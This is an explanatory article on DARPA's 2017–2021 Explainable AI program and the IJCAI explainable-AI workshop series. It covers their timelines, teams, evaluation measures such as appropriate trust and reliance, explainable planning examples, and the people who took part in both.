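# The IJCAI Explainable AI Workshop and DARPA's XAI Program

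## What the program and the workshop were

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the study of AI systems that can explain their decisions and behavior in a way people understand. Two efforts with that name began in 2017. In May, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the research agency of the US Department of Defense, started a four-year XAI program with selected teams, deadlines and evaluations. In August, an XAI workshop met for the first time at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), a long-running conference that covers all areas of AI. Any researcher could submit a paper to the workshop.

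The program and the workshop shared a subject, a name and some people, including David Aha of the Naval Research Laboratory (NRL), who led the program's evaluation team and co-chaired the workshop. No known document shows DARPA founding or sponsoring the workshop. DARPA's call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), describes six review meetings for the funded teams, with yearly site visits and a few trips to Washington, but no public workshop. The call for papers for the second workshop, *IJCAI Workshop on Explainable AI (XAI-18)* (Magazzeni, 2018), does not mention DARPA. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) lists IJCAI among several conferences that had held workshops on the subject, and Aha's author note mentions that he co-organized the 2018 workshop there, but neither passage credits DARPA with a role. IJCAI's 2017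 conference booklet, *26th International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence*, does not list DARPA as a sponsor either, but its list covers the whole conference and so is weaker evidence. At least one of these documents would probably have named DARPA if it had been a formal sponsor, though it could have encouraged the organizers informally without being mentioned in any of them.

### Opaque models and earlier systems

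A programmer who writes rules for a computer can reread them later. In machine learning, an algorithm instead adjusts the numbers inside a model until the model's outputs fit a set of training examples. A deep neural network, which passes its input through many layers of simple units, may hold millions of these numbers. The network forms its own internal representation of the data, which need not match concepts that people have words for. In an example from DARPA's slides, a network labels a photograph as a cat with a probability of 0.93 and gives the user no reason. Every step of the arithmetic is open to inspection, but the user has no description of it at a level that a person can follow.

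Some learned models are easier to understand than others. A decision tree, for example, is a series of questions that lead to an answer. DARPA assumed that such models were less accurate, and that the most accurate methods, especially deep networks, were the hardest to explain. Gunning and Aha illustrate this trade-off with a graph they call notional, meaning that it places the methods by judgment rather than by measurement.

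The rule-based systems of the 1970s and 1980s had been easier to explain. Mycin, a program that advised doctors on infections, could show the chain of rules behind its advice. But in DARPA's view, these older systems failed because they cost too much to build and broke down in real-world conditions. In 2004 Michael van Lent, William Fisher and Michael Mancuso used the phrase "explainable artificial intelligence" in a paper on an army training game whose computer-controlled soldiers could account for their actions after an exercise. DARPA revived the term and cited that paper in its call.

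### How DARPA organized the program

DARPA formulated the program in 2015, according to the retrospective *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021). David Gunning created it and managed it until 2019. He had earlier run the DARPA project that led to Apple's assistant Siri. Matt Turek, a computer vision researcher who had joined DARPA in July 2018, then ran the program until it ended in 2021.

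DARPA issued the call for proposals on 10 August 2016 and briefed prospective bidders the next day. In his slides for the briefing, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Gunning (2016) expected 8 to 12 developer teams, each costing roughly $800,000 to $2 million a year. DARPA chose 11, which would have cost about $9 million to $22 million a year in total at those planning figures, though the actual awards may have differed.

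Each developer team had to build a complete system, with a learning method that produces an explainable model and an interface that presents the explanation to the end user. Gunning wanted every team to include a machine learning group and a human-computer interaction group. When bidders asked which half mattered more, DARPA replied in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked Questions* (2016) that it would weight them equally.

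A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), studied how people explain and understand. DARPA asked this psychology team to summarize existing theories of explanation, turn them into a computational model that could predict how well an explanation would work, and advise everyone else. DARPA chose NRL as a separate evaluator without inviting bids. NRL helped define the tests and did not compete as a developer.

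Developers worked on data analytics, autonomy or both. In data analytics, an intelligence analyst receives recommendations from software that searches large collections of video, images and text for things such as two trucks being loaded. Some recommendations are false alarms, so the analyst has to decide which items to report. In autonomy, an operator sends a simulated drone or other vehicle on missions and later has to decide which tasks to trust it with. Data analytics also represented classification, which learns from labeled examples, and autonomy represented reinforcement learning, which learns a policy for acting through trial and reward. Three teams worked on both areas, three on autonomy alone and five on data analytics alone.

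The following list of teams is based on Gunning's November 2017 program update, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. Most of the lead institutions had partners. Berkeley, for example, worked with Boston University, the University of Amsterdam and the company Kitware.

| Lead institution | Principal investigator | Area | Approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| UC Berkeley | Trevor Darrell | Both | Deep networks that justify their outputs, in part by modeling the user's beliefs |
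| Charles River Analytics | Brian Ruttenberg | Both | Experiments on a trained model that yield a causal account, told as a narrative |
| UCLA | Song-Chun Zhu | Both | Graphs that explain a scene or task by its parts, causes and utilities |
| Oregon State | Alan Fern | Autonomy | Game-playing agents whose learned decisions testers can inspect |
| PARC | Mark Stefik | Autonomy | Common terms for a simulated drone and its user, built on a cognitive model |
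| Carnegie Mellon | Geoff Gordon | Autonomy | Explainable reinforcement learning |
| SRI International | Giedrius Burachas, Mohamed Amer | Analytics | Attention mechanisms that point to the visual evidence for an answer |
| Raytheon BBN | William Ferguson | Analytics | Answers backed by statements, highlighted regions, similar cases and rejected alternatives |
| UT Dallas | Vibhav Gogate | Analytics | Probabilistic logic models that allow efficient reasoning |
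| Texas A&M | Xia Hu | Analytics | Simple models that mimic deep ones |
| Rutgers | Patrick Shafto | Analytics | Training examples chosen to teach the user what a model has inferred |
| IHMC | Robert Hoffman | Psychology | Theories of explanation and ways to measure its effects |

The program ran in two phases. During the first, which lasted 18 months from May 2017, the developers demonstrated their systems on test problems they chose themselves, and the first formal evaluations followed in the fall of 2018. For the 30-month second phase, DARPA originally intended to set common problems so that it could compare the teams. By 2019 that plan had changed, and Gunning and Aha describe problems that the developers and the evaluator selected together. Throughout the program, all teams under contract had to send DARPA monthly reports, and the developers had to deliver software toolkits at the end.

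### Three technical strategies

DARPA's call described three ways to make learned models explainable. Bidders could combine them or propose something else.

Deep explanation modifies or adds to a neural network so that it produces reasons along with answers. DARPA pointed to 2016 work by Lisa Anne Hendricks and colleagues, in which one network analyzes a photograph of a bird and a second, related to image-captioning software, writes a sentence justifying the identification. In the example on Gunning's slides, the system identifies a downy woodpecker and gives as reasons its black and white coloring and the red spot on its crown. The weakness of this design is that the sentence can be true of the bird without reflecting what the first network relied on.

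People can read an interpretable model directly. DARPA's example was the Bayesian rule list of Benjamin Letham, Cynthia Rudin and colleagues (2015), an ordered series of if-then rules learned from data to predict strokes. A doctor goes down the list to the first rule that fits the patient and reads off the risk. The list is both the model and the explanation, so the two cannot differ. DARPA was concerned about the accuracy of interpretable models.

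Model induction treats the original model as a black box and doesn't change it. The best-known such method is LIME, which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published in 2016. To explain a single decision, LIME makes many altered copies of the input, such as a text with some words removed, and records the model's output for each. It then fits a weighted sum to those outputs, counting copies close to the original more heavily. The largest weights indicate the words that most influenced the decision. Since LIME needs only inputs and outputs, it works with almost any model, but the weighted sum is an approximation that holds for inputs close to the original and may mislead for others.

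A team could fit more than one of these categories. In his 2017 update, Gunning listed six of the eleven teams under deep explanation and also used one of them, Charles River Analytics, as his example of model induction.

### The workshop

For its 2017 conference, IJCAI asked for workshop proposals from volunteer committees of two to four people who did not all work at the same institution. Each committee had to submit a draft call for papers, a schedule, a tentative program committee and its members' résumés. A selection committee judged the proposals on technical interest, quality, balance across topics and the organizers' experience, and it could ask organizers to merge overlapping proposals. IJCAI provided publicity, logistics and a room, and the organizers built the website, advertised the meeting and ran the day. Participants paid a fee to cover the costs, so a workshop could run without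 an outside sponsor, but IJCAI reserved the right to cancel one that drew too few participants.

The first XAI workshop took place in Melbourne on 20 August 2017, two days before the main conference sessions. IJCAI listed it as "Explainable AI", one of 39 workshops that year. The organizers invited Raymond Sheh of the Intelligent Robots Group at Curtin University to give the opening talk. Their website was up by mid-May, with a list of related work. In *Explainable AI* (2017), a paper submitted to the workshop, Tim Miller and colleagues surveyed the listed articles to see how far the field drew on the social sciences.

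In July 2018 in Stockholm, the workshop joined three others in a three-day event that IJCAI's *Workshops* page calls a federation on fairness, interpretability and explainability. The other three covered fairness and accountability in machine learning, human interpretability, and interpretable deep learning. Authors could submit long papers of six pages or short ones of four, and the organizers published accepted papers on the workshop's website. Magazzeni, one of the chairs, invited work on hand-coded models as well as learned ones, a broader scope than the program's.

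The third workshop was part of IJCAI 2019 in Macau. Miller (2019) announced in *CFP*, the call for papers, that it would take place on one of the days from 10 to 12 August. The pandemic delayed the 2020 conference, and the fourth workshop met online on 8 January 2021, Japanese time, with a separate schedule for participants in the Americas. The series outlasted DARPA's program, and IJCAI hosted another edition on 17 August 2025.

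### The order of events

The early dates of the program and the workshop interlock:

- **July 2016:** Gunning spoke about explainable AI at a workshop of IJCAI-16 in New York.
- **10 August 2016:** DARPA published its call for proposals.
- **1 November 2016:** Bidders' proposals to DARPA fell due.
- **27 November 2016:** Proposals for IJCAI-17 workshops fell due.
- **19 December 2016:** IJCAI was to announce its decisions on the workshops.
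- **May 2017:** The program began, with a kick-off meeting from 9 to 11 May.
- **20 August 2017:** The workshop met for the first time.

DARPA published its call more than 15 weeks before workshop proposals were due, and by then Gunning had already presented the subject to an IJCAI audience. The workshop's organizers could easily have known of the program and taken the name from it. They cannot have built the workshop on the program's results, because IJCAI chose its workshops more than four months before the research started. Discussion at the workshop cannot have shaped the program's original design either, because DARPA had published that design a year before the workshop met in Melbourne. Either could still have influenced the other later.

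The dates cannot establish whether DARPA suggested the workshop to anyone or in what capacity Aha helped to organize it. On 26 August 2016 DARPA told bidders that it had an unnamed candidate in mind for the evaluator's role but had finalized nothing. By November 2017 Gunning was listing Aha as the head of the evaluation at NRL. If NRL took on the role only after November 2016, the workshop proposal was submitted before Aha had a formal part in the program.

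The timing could also reflect a wider rise of interest behind both the workshop and the program. Two of the workshops that joined the federation in Stockholm began before DARPA's research did, the one on fairness in 2014 and the one on human interpretability in 2016. IJCAI also had its own reason to welcome the subject, because it had made autonomy the special theme of its 2017 conference and had asked for workshop proposals on it.

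## What both meant by an explanation for an end user

DARPA defined explainable AI by what a user can learn from a system. According to Gunning and Aha, an explainable system can explain its reasons to a human user, describe its own strengths and weaknesses, and convey how it will behave in the future. By this definition, a drone that explains to its operator why it turned back must also convey in which conditions it flies badly and what it is likely to do on the next mission. In the 2016 call for proposals, Gunning added that a system might "perhaps" also show users how to correct its mistakes, though he thought most learning systems of the time could not do this.

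In his slides for bidders, Gunning listed six questions that users of opaque systems have. The drone examples beside them here are invented.

| Gunning's question | What a drone operator might ask |
|---|---|
| Why did you do that? | Why did the drone turn back before the second target? |
| Why not something else? | Why didn't it fly around the storm? |
| When do you succeed? | In what weather does it finish its missions? |
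| When do you fail? | Does it lose its way over water? |
| When can I trust you? | Can I let it choose its own route tonight? |
| How do I correct an error? | How do I stop it from taking shadows for obstacles? |

The question of why the drone did one thing and not another is about a single decision, while the questions about success, failure and trust are about the whole system, and a useful answer to those has to hold for cases the user has not seen yet. Gunning also listed what users should be able to say once they have explanations. His statement for the question about errors is "I know why you erred", so a user could reach the program's goal without being able to fix anything.

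Gunning and Aha give two reasons why DARPA named the program after "explainable" AI rather than interpretable, comprehensible or transparent AI. DARPA wanted to make systems easier to understand through effective explanations, and the program's researchers were interested in the psychology of explanation. Interpretability and transparency are usually properties of a model, whereas an explanation also involves the person who receives it. The program's psychology team stated this view in *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018), describing explanation as an interaction and arguing that no statement is an explanation in itself.

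### Users and developers

The program's end user depends on a system's decisions, recommendations or actions and needs to understand the reasons for them. DARPA told bidders that this person would be an expert in the relevant field, such as intelligence analysis, but not in machine learning or AI. Simone Stumpf of the University of Glasgow described the 2016 vision similarly in a talk summarized in *Explainability in Focus*, a report on a 2025 research seminar.

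A developer and an end user need different explanations of the same system. Suppose a drone's neural network mistakes shadows for obstacles. A developer would benefit from a picture of which units in the network respond to dark edges, because the developer can change the network or its training data. The drone's operator can change neither, and needs to know that its obstacle warnings are unreliable when the sun is low. The operator could not easily work that out from the picture of the network.

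Gunning's call favored the operator by limiting research on visual analytics and interactive machine learning to work that helped explain models to end users, and by prioritizing explanations of mission decisions over those of low-level motor control. Miller and colleagues made a related point in *Explainable AI*, criticizing researchers for building explanations for themselves.

Some of the program's users were close to being developers. Oregon State designed its interface for test pilots who decide whether a new system is fit for use, and UT Dallas let users debug its model and suggest other explanations.

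DARPA and its psychology team differed on how far an explanation depends on the individual user. DARPA told bidders that they did not have to tailor explanations to a user's expertise and that it would choose test participants with average knowledge of the subject. According to Hoffman and colleagues, what counts as an explanation depends on what the user already knows, needs and is trying to do. Testing people with similar knowledge avoids the disagreement in practice, but the results may not hold for beginners or specialists.

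### The workshop's calls for papers

The workshop's organizers described explanation in much the same way. In the 2018 call, Magazzeni wrote that explanations should give users insight into a system's models and decisions to improve "the user's performance on a related task". His example was a delivery drone that tells its remote operator why it is operating normally and when it will deviate, such as to avoid leaving a fragile package in an unsafe place. The operator could then manage a group of drones better.

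In 2019 Miller kept the drone example and also argued that AI research had measured success by the accuracy of decisions and neglected how well the people receiving them understood them. He proposed measures "involving user satisfaction, mental model alignment, or human-system task performance".

| | Program | 2018 workshop | 2019 workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example users | Intelligence analyst, operator of an autonomous vehicle | Drone operator, doctor | Drone operator, recipient of medical advice |
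| Review of a mission | "After-action review" | "After action reporting" | "After action reporting" |
| User satisfaction | A measure | Not mentioned | A measure |
| Mental model | A measure | Not mentioned | A measure, as "alignment" |
| Task performance | A measure | The purpose of explaining | A measure |
| Trust | Part of the goal and a measure | Not mentioned | A reason to want explanations |
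| Correcting the system | An optional extra | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Models to explain | Learned | Learned or hand-coded | Any, however acquired |

The wording matches most closely on task performance. In the notes to his 2016 slides, Gunning planned to have surrogate users work with a system and its explanations to "perform a related task", and the 2018 call uses almost the same phrase. The three measures in Miller's call also appear, in the same order, in Gunning's evaluation framework. Researchers on human-machine interaction already used most of these terms, so the overlap does not prove that the workshop's organizers copied them. But Aha worked on both efforts and could easily have carried the wording from one to the other.

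DARPA and the workshop differed most clearly on trust. DARPA wanted users to trust systems appropriately and planned to test whether they did. Neither workshop call lists appropriate trust among its aims or measures, although Miller's call mentions people's need to judge whether decisions are correct.

### Measuring an explanation

Gunning's original framework measured user satisfaction, mental models, task performance and trust, with correctability as "extra credit". By 2019 Gunning and Aha had added the goodness of the explanation itself, and their table of measures no longer included correctability. They also measured whether making the learned model explainable had made it less accurate.

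**Explanation goodness** is the quality of an explanation judged against criteria such as clarity and precision. Researchers can judge it without involving users. Hoffman and colleagues provide a checklist and recommend judges who did not build the system. The psychology team's literature review, *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), found that most earlier studies had not assessed goodness in advance.

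**Explanation satisfaction** is the degree to which users feel that they understand the system. After working with it, they rate statements about whether an explanation was, for example, complete, sufficiently detailed and useful for their goals. Hoffman and colleagues tried their scale on eight volunteers, who rated good and deliberately bad explanations of things like cruise control. The good explanations averaged 42.75 and the bad ones 30.00, a large but only marginally significant difference. The volunteers were students and junior researchers at Hoffman's own institute. Even a reliable scale would measure only how well users feel they understand, and people often overestimate their understanding of complex systems.

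The **mental model** is the user's picture of how the system works. A researcher can test it by showing the user a new case and asking what the system will do. Hoffman and colleagues advise also asking for a confidence rating and a reason, since a correct answer may be a guess. They recommend using more than one test, because a person may draw a good diagram of a system and still predict its behavior badly.

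**Task performance** is how well the user and the system do the job together, for example how many rescue missions they complete in a given time. A user can perform well with a poor mental model. Hoffman and colleagues cite experiments in which people controlled a simulated factory process well while misunderstanding how it worked.

**Appropriate trust** means knowing when to rely on the system and when not to. Hoffman and colleagues distinguish justified from unjustified trust, and justified from unjustified mistrust. A skeptical user might come to trust an image classifier after a good explanation, then see it make a mistake no human would make and doubt everything it does. Because trust can change, they recommend measuring it repeatedly during an experiment. A later paper from the psychology team, *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021), adds that an explanation should raise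 trust only where the trust is justified.

The psychology team linked these measures in a model. Instruction gives the user a first mental model of the system, good and satisfying explanations improve it, and a better mental model leads to better performance and more appropriate trust. Hoffman and colleagues present these links as hypotheses. A user may like an explanation but learn nothing from it, or understand a system well but lack the time to use that understanding. An evaluation that measured only satisfaction could miss both problems.

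### Four test conditions

NRL, the program's evaluator, prepared a template for the developers' first experiments with help from the psychology team. Gunning and Aha describe four conditions:

1. **Without explanation:** The user performs a task with the explainable system, but the system gives no explanations.
2. **With explanation:** The same system explains every recommendation, decision or action.
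3. **Partial explanation:** The system leaves out some features of its explanations.
4. **Control:** The user works with a state-of-the-art system that cannot explain itself.

The same learned model runs with and without explanations, so a difference between those conditions comes from the explanations. Partial explanations help identify which features matter. A control using the best opaque model is necessary because an explainable model might be less accurate. If users did better with explanations than without them but worse than with the control, the explanations would have helped, but not enough to make up for the weaker model.

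### Why better performance can mislead

In an invented example, a drone advises its operator on 100 decisions, and its advice is right in 80 of them. The operator decides correctly by accepting the advice when it is right or rejecting it when it is wrong.

Without an explanation, the operator cannot tell the drone's good advice from its bad advice and accepts 80% of each. One team adds an explanation that is merely persuasive, and the operator accepts 95% of both. Another team's explanation shows when the drone is likely to be wrong, and the operator accepts 90% of the good advice and 30% of the bad.

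| Explanation | Good advice accepted (of 80) | Bad advice rejected (of 20) | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 4 | 68 |
| Persuasive | 76 | 1 | 77 |
| Informative | 72 | 14 | 86 |

The persuasive explanation leads to nine more correct decisions, so an evaluator who counted only correct decisions would call it a success. But the operator now accepts 19 of the 20 pieces of bad advice, up from 16, and has learned nothing about when the drone fails. The operator would do even better by accepting all the advice, which would give 80 correct decisions. Only the informative explanation helps the operator do better than the drone's advice alone.

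The gain from persuasion comes from the drone's accuracy. If *p* is the share of advice that is right, *g* the share of good advice that the operator accepts and *b* the share of bad advice that the operator accepts, the share of correct decisions is

*pg* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*).

When the operator cannot tell good advice from bad, *g* and *b* are equal, and each extra percentage point of acceptance changes performance by 2*p* − 1 points. With *p* at 0.8, that is 0.6 points, so a 15-point rise in acceptance produces the nine extra correct decisions. If the drone were right in only 40 of 100 cases, the same rise would reduce correct decisions from 44 to 41. Any explanation that makes people accept more advice will therefore seem to work as long as the system is right more than half the time. DARPA had told bidders that an explanation only had to give users an understandable rationale, not persuade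 them of its correctness.

The overall acceptance rate is no better as a test. Without an explanation, the operator accepts 80 pieces of advice, exactly as many as are right. With the informative explanation, the operator accepts 78 but makes 18 more correct decisions. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) distinguish mathematically between the loss caused by following advice too often or too rarely and the loss caused by following it in the wrong cases, which they call discrimination loss. They count only cases in which the person's own judgment differs from the AI's, because reliance can't be measured when the two agree. To apply their method to the drone, an experimenter would have to record the operator's own decision before showing the advice.

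The evaluator would at least need separate figures for good and bad advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) makes the same distinction and notes that some researchers look only at whether people and AI together are more accurate than people alone. The problem remained after DARPA's program ended. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance through people's behavior and found that researchers still had not agreed on how to measure it.

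### Machine learning or all of AI

The program and the workshop differed mainly in the systems they covered. In June 2018 Aha spoke about both to planning researchers in Delft, at a workshop of the International Conference on Automated Planning and Scheduling (ICAPS). According to the abstract of his talk on the workshop's page, ICAPS's *EXplainable AI Planning* (2018), all 11 of the program's projects focused on machine learning, and the program "could have been called XML rather than XAI", with ML standing for machine learning. Aha described the coming IJCAI workshop as broad in focus and not limited to machine learning.

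DARPA deliberately chose the narrower scope because, according to Gunning's call, the most critical and most opaque parts of AI systems relied on machine learning. The call allowed explanations to cover planning, decision or control modules in an autonomous system, but each developer team still had to supply a machine learning technique.

Researchers made use of the workshop's wider scope. *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* (2019) mentions many contributions on planning at the 2017 and 2018 workshops, although most XAI research at the time concerned machine learning. IJCAI's 2025 workshop still had this wider scope, with separate tracks for interpretable machine learning, explainable sequential decision-making, and human-centered XAI.

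A planner that uses no machine learning illustrates the difference. Its programmers write down the possible actions and each action's conditions and effects. The planner then searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the present situation to a goal. The programmers can inspect every part of it, but the user may still not understand the resulting plan.

In *Explainable Planning*, a paper for the first IJCAI workshop, Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017) work through such a case. Two rovers have to collect rock and soil data, take a photograph and transmit the results. The planner produces a schedule that takes 53 time units, in which Rover0 samples the rock and Rover1 does most of the rest. The user asks why Rover0 took the sample. The planner could reply that Rover0 needs the sample to transmit the data later, but anyone reading the short plan can see that. The user more likely wants to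 know why Rover1 did not take the sample.

To answer, Fox and colleagues remove Rover0's sampling action from the available options and run the planner again. The new plan takes 63 time units, so giving the job to Rover1 adds ten. But Rover1 now does everything, and the user may ask why. When they require the planner to use Rover0 somewhere, it sends the rover on a pointless drive. When they require Rover0 to achieve one of the mission's goals without sampling the rock, the planner finds no plan, because Rover0 cannot reach the soil site and only Rover1 has a camera suitable for the photograph.

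This exchange shows the user why the planner did not do something else and what Rover0 can and cannot contribute. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) sets a formal standard for such answers. The user should be able to verify either that the planner could not have produced the alternative or that the alternative is no better. The rover answer only partly meets this standard, because 63 units is the length of the best alternative the planner found, and a shorter one might exist.

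Fox and colleagues also cover future behavior. In another example, an underwater vehicle detects during a mission that two points on its planned route are not connected. The software traces the problem to a movement scheduled much later and shows the operator which assumption failed and why the vehicle needs a new plan.

The planner can thus provide the reasons, limits and view of what will happen next that make up DARPA's definition of an explanation. Evaluators could test its users with the program's own measures, for example by asking them to predict which rover will do a new task. Fox and colleagues could present this work at the workshop, but to qualify as one of DARPA's developers, a team with only this planner would first have had to make it part of a system that learns.

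## Who took part in both

David Aha held senior roles in both the program and the workshop for longer than anyone else on record. According to his biography on a Lehigh University site, he joined NRL in 1992, two years after completing his doctorate. He led a section of NRL's Navy Center for Applied Research in AI from 2007 to 2019, then became the center's director.

Two of his research interests, case-based reasoning and goal reasoning, bear on explanation. Case-based reasoning solves a new problem by adapting the solution to a similar old one, so a system that uses it can show the user the earlier case as a reason. Goal reasoning concerns agents that can change their objectives as well as their plans. In *Goal Reasoning* (2018), Aha gives the example of the United States, which abandoned its stated aim of peace with the Axis powers after 7 December 1941. An agent that can drop the goal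 it was given has more to explain to its operator than one that only changes its plans. In the workshop's 2018 call for papers, Magazzeni gave goal reasoning as the only example of research on intelligent agents, and in the 2019 call, Miller included case-based methods among the kinds of machine learning the workshop welcomed.

Aha also had long experience testing other people's systems. He launched the UCI Repository, a collection of data sets that researchers use to compare learning algorithms. He led or co-led the evaluation teams for DARPA's XAI, Transfer Learning, Deep Learning and SAIL-ON programs. SAIL-ON dealt with situations that are new to a system.

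The workshop's first web pages were on Aha's personal site. Footnotes in *Explainable AI* and in the paper by Fox and colleagues give the 2017 address, and the 2018 call gives a similar one. For 2019 and 2020 the organizers used Google's free website service. This is consistent with an event run by volunteers, but it doesn't show who paid for it.

Aha had led the evaluation earlier, but Eric Vorm, a cognitive systems engineer at NRL, led the team in the final year, according to the program's 2021 retrospective. The workshop's 2020 edition met during that year, in January 2021. Aha was still one of its chairs, but Vorm was neither a chair nor one of the 42 members of the program committee. The connection between the evaluation and the workshop therefore seems to have depended more on Aha himself than on his role as leader of the evaluation.

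### What the evaluator could decide

NRL helped decide how the program measured success. It prepared the template for the first experiments, helped choose the later test problems, and scored the design of each user study in the final year, including its task, participants, hypothesis, data collection and analysis.

DARPA made the larger decisions, such as setting the program's goals and choosing the teams. NRL also could not approve human-subject experiments on its own, because a local review board and then a Defense Department office had to examine each protocol.

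NRL handled some of the program's money. *Explaining Contrasting Categories* (Pazzani, Feghahati and colleagues, 2018) acknowledges funding from the program "under a contract from NRL". Michael Pazzani, the first author, had edited the 2017 workshop's papers with Aha and others. The acknowledgment does not state who at NRL awarded the contract or what it covered.

Gunning and Aha mention both of Aha's roles in an author note without treating them as a conflict. There is no mention of a conflict in his biography or the workshop's calls from 2018 to 2020 either, but such documents rarely include one. In principle, the roles could have conflicted. In July 2018 Aha chaired the workshop with Trevor Darrell, whose Berkeley team faced the program's first formal evaluation that fall. An evaluator in that position might judge a colleague's work too kindly, and a chair might favor papers from teams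 whose success reflects well on the program.

No evidence suggests that either happened, and a place at the workshop had modest value. In 2020 the reviewers did not know the authors' names, and the organizers did not publish accepted papers in archival proceedings.

### What counts as a link to the program

How many people took part in both depends on what counts as taking part in the program. The best evidence is a published account that names someone as a team's principal investigator, as a team member, or as part of the evaluation. Gunning and Aha thank the principal investigators by name and cite some papers by the investigators' colleagues as the teams' work. Alan Fern of Oregon State, for example, clearly took part.

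A shared institution is much weaker evidence. Large universities employ many AI researchers, and a contract with one group reveals little about the others.

An acknowledgment of program funding connects work to the program even if none of its authors belonged to a listed team. Pazzani and his coauthors worked at the University of California, Riverside, which is not on DARPA's list, so a search by institution would have missed them. Their subject was close to the program's question "Why not something else?" They tracked the eyes of four experienced bird watchers looking at 12 birds in six sets of similar species. They then had a neural network highlight the parts of a photograph that most distinguished its first choice from its second. When the network identified a cerulean warbler, for instance, it highlighted the eye and throat, which help distinguish the bird from a black-throated blue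 warbler.

One paper from the 2020 workshop is hard to classify. David Bayani and Stefan Mitsch of Carnegie Mellon presented *Fanoos*, a method for explaining learned systems interactively and at several levels of detail. The subject fits DARPA's program, and Carnegie Mellon led one of the program's developer teams and supplied researchers to another, led by PARC. But Gunning and Aha name neither author. They list Zico Kolter as Carnegie Mellon's principal investigator, in place of Geoff Gordon, whom Gunning had listed in 2017, and they describe the team's work as explainable reinforcement learning. The workshop's agenda lists affiliations but not funding. This evidence links the paper to the program only through a shared institution, though an acknowledgment of DARPA's support would change its classification.

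A principal investigator may have other grants, so a paper with that person's name on it need not be a product of the program. The counts below measure who took part, so they may overstate how much of the work DARPA paid for.

### The overlap by edition

Six people edited the papers of the 2017 workshop: Aha, Darrell, Pazzani, Darryn Reid, Claude Sammut and Peter Stone. The editors of workshop papers are usually the organizers, but IJCAI had asked for organizing committees of two to four people, so some of the six may have joined after the proposal or only helped with the papers.

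In the table, a dash means that no link is known.

| Edition and role | Total | Named in the program | Shared institution only | Acknowledged funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 editors | 6 | Aha, Darrell | Stone | Pazzani |
| 2017 listed speakers | 8 | Darrell | – | – |
| 2018 chairs | 4 | Aha, Darrell | – | – |
| 2019 chairs | 4 | Aha | – | – |
| 2020 chairs | 5 | Aha | – | – |
| 2020 invited speakers | 4 | Fern, Gogate, Mueller | – | – |
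| 2020 contributed papers | 18 | 2 (Oregon State, UCLA) | 1 (Carnegie Mellon) | – |
| 2020 program committee | 42 | Aha, Fern, Liu, Mueller, Shafto | Floyd, Roberts | – |

Stone worked at the University of Texas at Austin, which supplied researchers to Raytheon BBN's team. Ninghao Liu of Texas A&M counts as a named participant because Gunning and Aha, when describing the Texas A&M team's system, cite two papers that Liu wrote with the team's principal investigator, Xia Hu. Mark Roberts worked at NRL, and Michael Floyd worked at Knexus Research, which helped with the evaluation. According to slides on the National Academies site, two other Knexus employees and Aha wrote the report on the first phase's evaluations.

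For 2018 and 2019, the comparison covers only the chairs, because the calls for papers name no speakers. This leaves a large gap for 2019. The *Report on the 2019 International Joint Conferences on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) records more than 160 registered attendees at that year's workshop, the most of any workshop at the conference, along with one invited talk and 23 oral presentations. It is unclear how many of those presentations, if any, program researchers gave.

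In the years that can be compared, program members' share of the workshop chairs fell from half in 2018 to a fifth in 2020, while their share of the invited speakers rose from one in eight in 2017 to three in four in 2020. The program had been running for only three months when the first workshop met, so its teams had little to present. They had nearly finished their work by the time the 2020 workshop met in January 2021.

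In 2020, program members gave three of the four invited talks but contributed only two of the 18 papers. If those five contributions had been distributed at random among the 22 talks and papers, the chance of at least three being invited talks would have been only about 2%. The organizers chose the speakers, while anyone could submit a paper, so the difference probably reflects whom the organizers knew and thought worth hearing. They need not have favored DARPA's program itself, since principal investigators of large projects are often prominent enough to be invited anyway.

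These three speakers appeared in the Americas session, which Aha opened with Rosina Weber of Drexel University. Shane Mueller of the psychology team discussed how doctors explain a changed diagnosis. Fern's talk was titled "Don't Get Fooled by Explanations". Vibhav Gogate of UT Dallas spoke on cutset networks, one of the model families his team was developing for DARPA. The fourth invited speaker, Simone Stumpf, then at City University London, spoke in the European session on cooperation between AI and human-computer interaction researchers. None of the 11 papers in that session has a known link to the program, compared with two of the seven in the Americas session.

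### Tim Miller and the psychology team

Tim Miller of the University of Melbourne was the main contact for the workshop in 2019 and 2020. He is not in DARPA's list of teams and is not counted in the table. But in 2018 he wrote the fourth part of the series "Explaining Explanation", an article on deep networks, with Robert Hoffman, Mueller, Gary Klein and William Clancey. Hoffman led the psychology team, and Gunning and Aha cite all four parts as accounts of that team's method.

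The citation shows that Miller was working with members of the psychology team on an article before he issued the 2019 call, but it does not establish that he belonged to the team or that DARPA paid him. The call's three measures match the program's, and Miller could have picked them up from Hoffman and Mueller rather than from Aha.

### Participants from outside the program

Most of the people who shaped the workshop had no known part in DARPA's program. One of them was Daniele Magazzeni of King's College London. He was the workshop chair for the whole of IJCAI in 2017, spoke on explainable planning at the first XAI workshop, and co-chaired the next three. Apart from Aha, he is the only person known to have had a prominent role in all four. A 2017 paper from his group, by Fox, Long and Magazzeni, mentions DARPA's program at the start.

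Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, then president of the Association for the Advancement of AI, presented a formal account of explanation at the 2017 workshop. In this account, a robot plans with its own model of the task, *M*, while the person working with it has a different model of the robot, *M*ₕ. The robot can either act as the person would expect from *M*ₕ, which Kambhampati calls explicable behavior, or explain itself to bring *M*ₕ closer to *M*. DARPA's Berkeley and UCLA teams also modeled the user's beliefs, so researchers inside and outside the program were using the idea. Kambhampati coauthored a paper on designing for explicability for the 2020 workshop.

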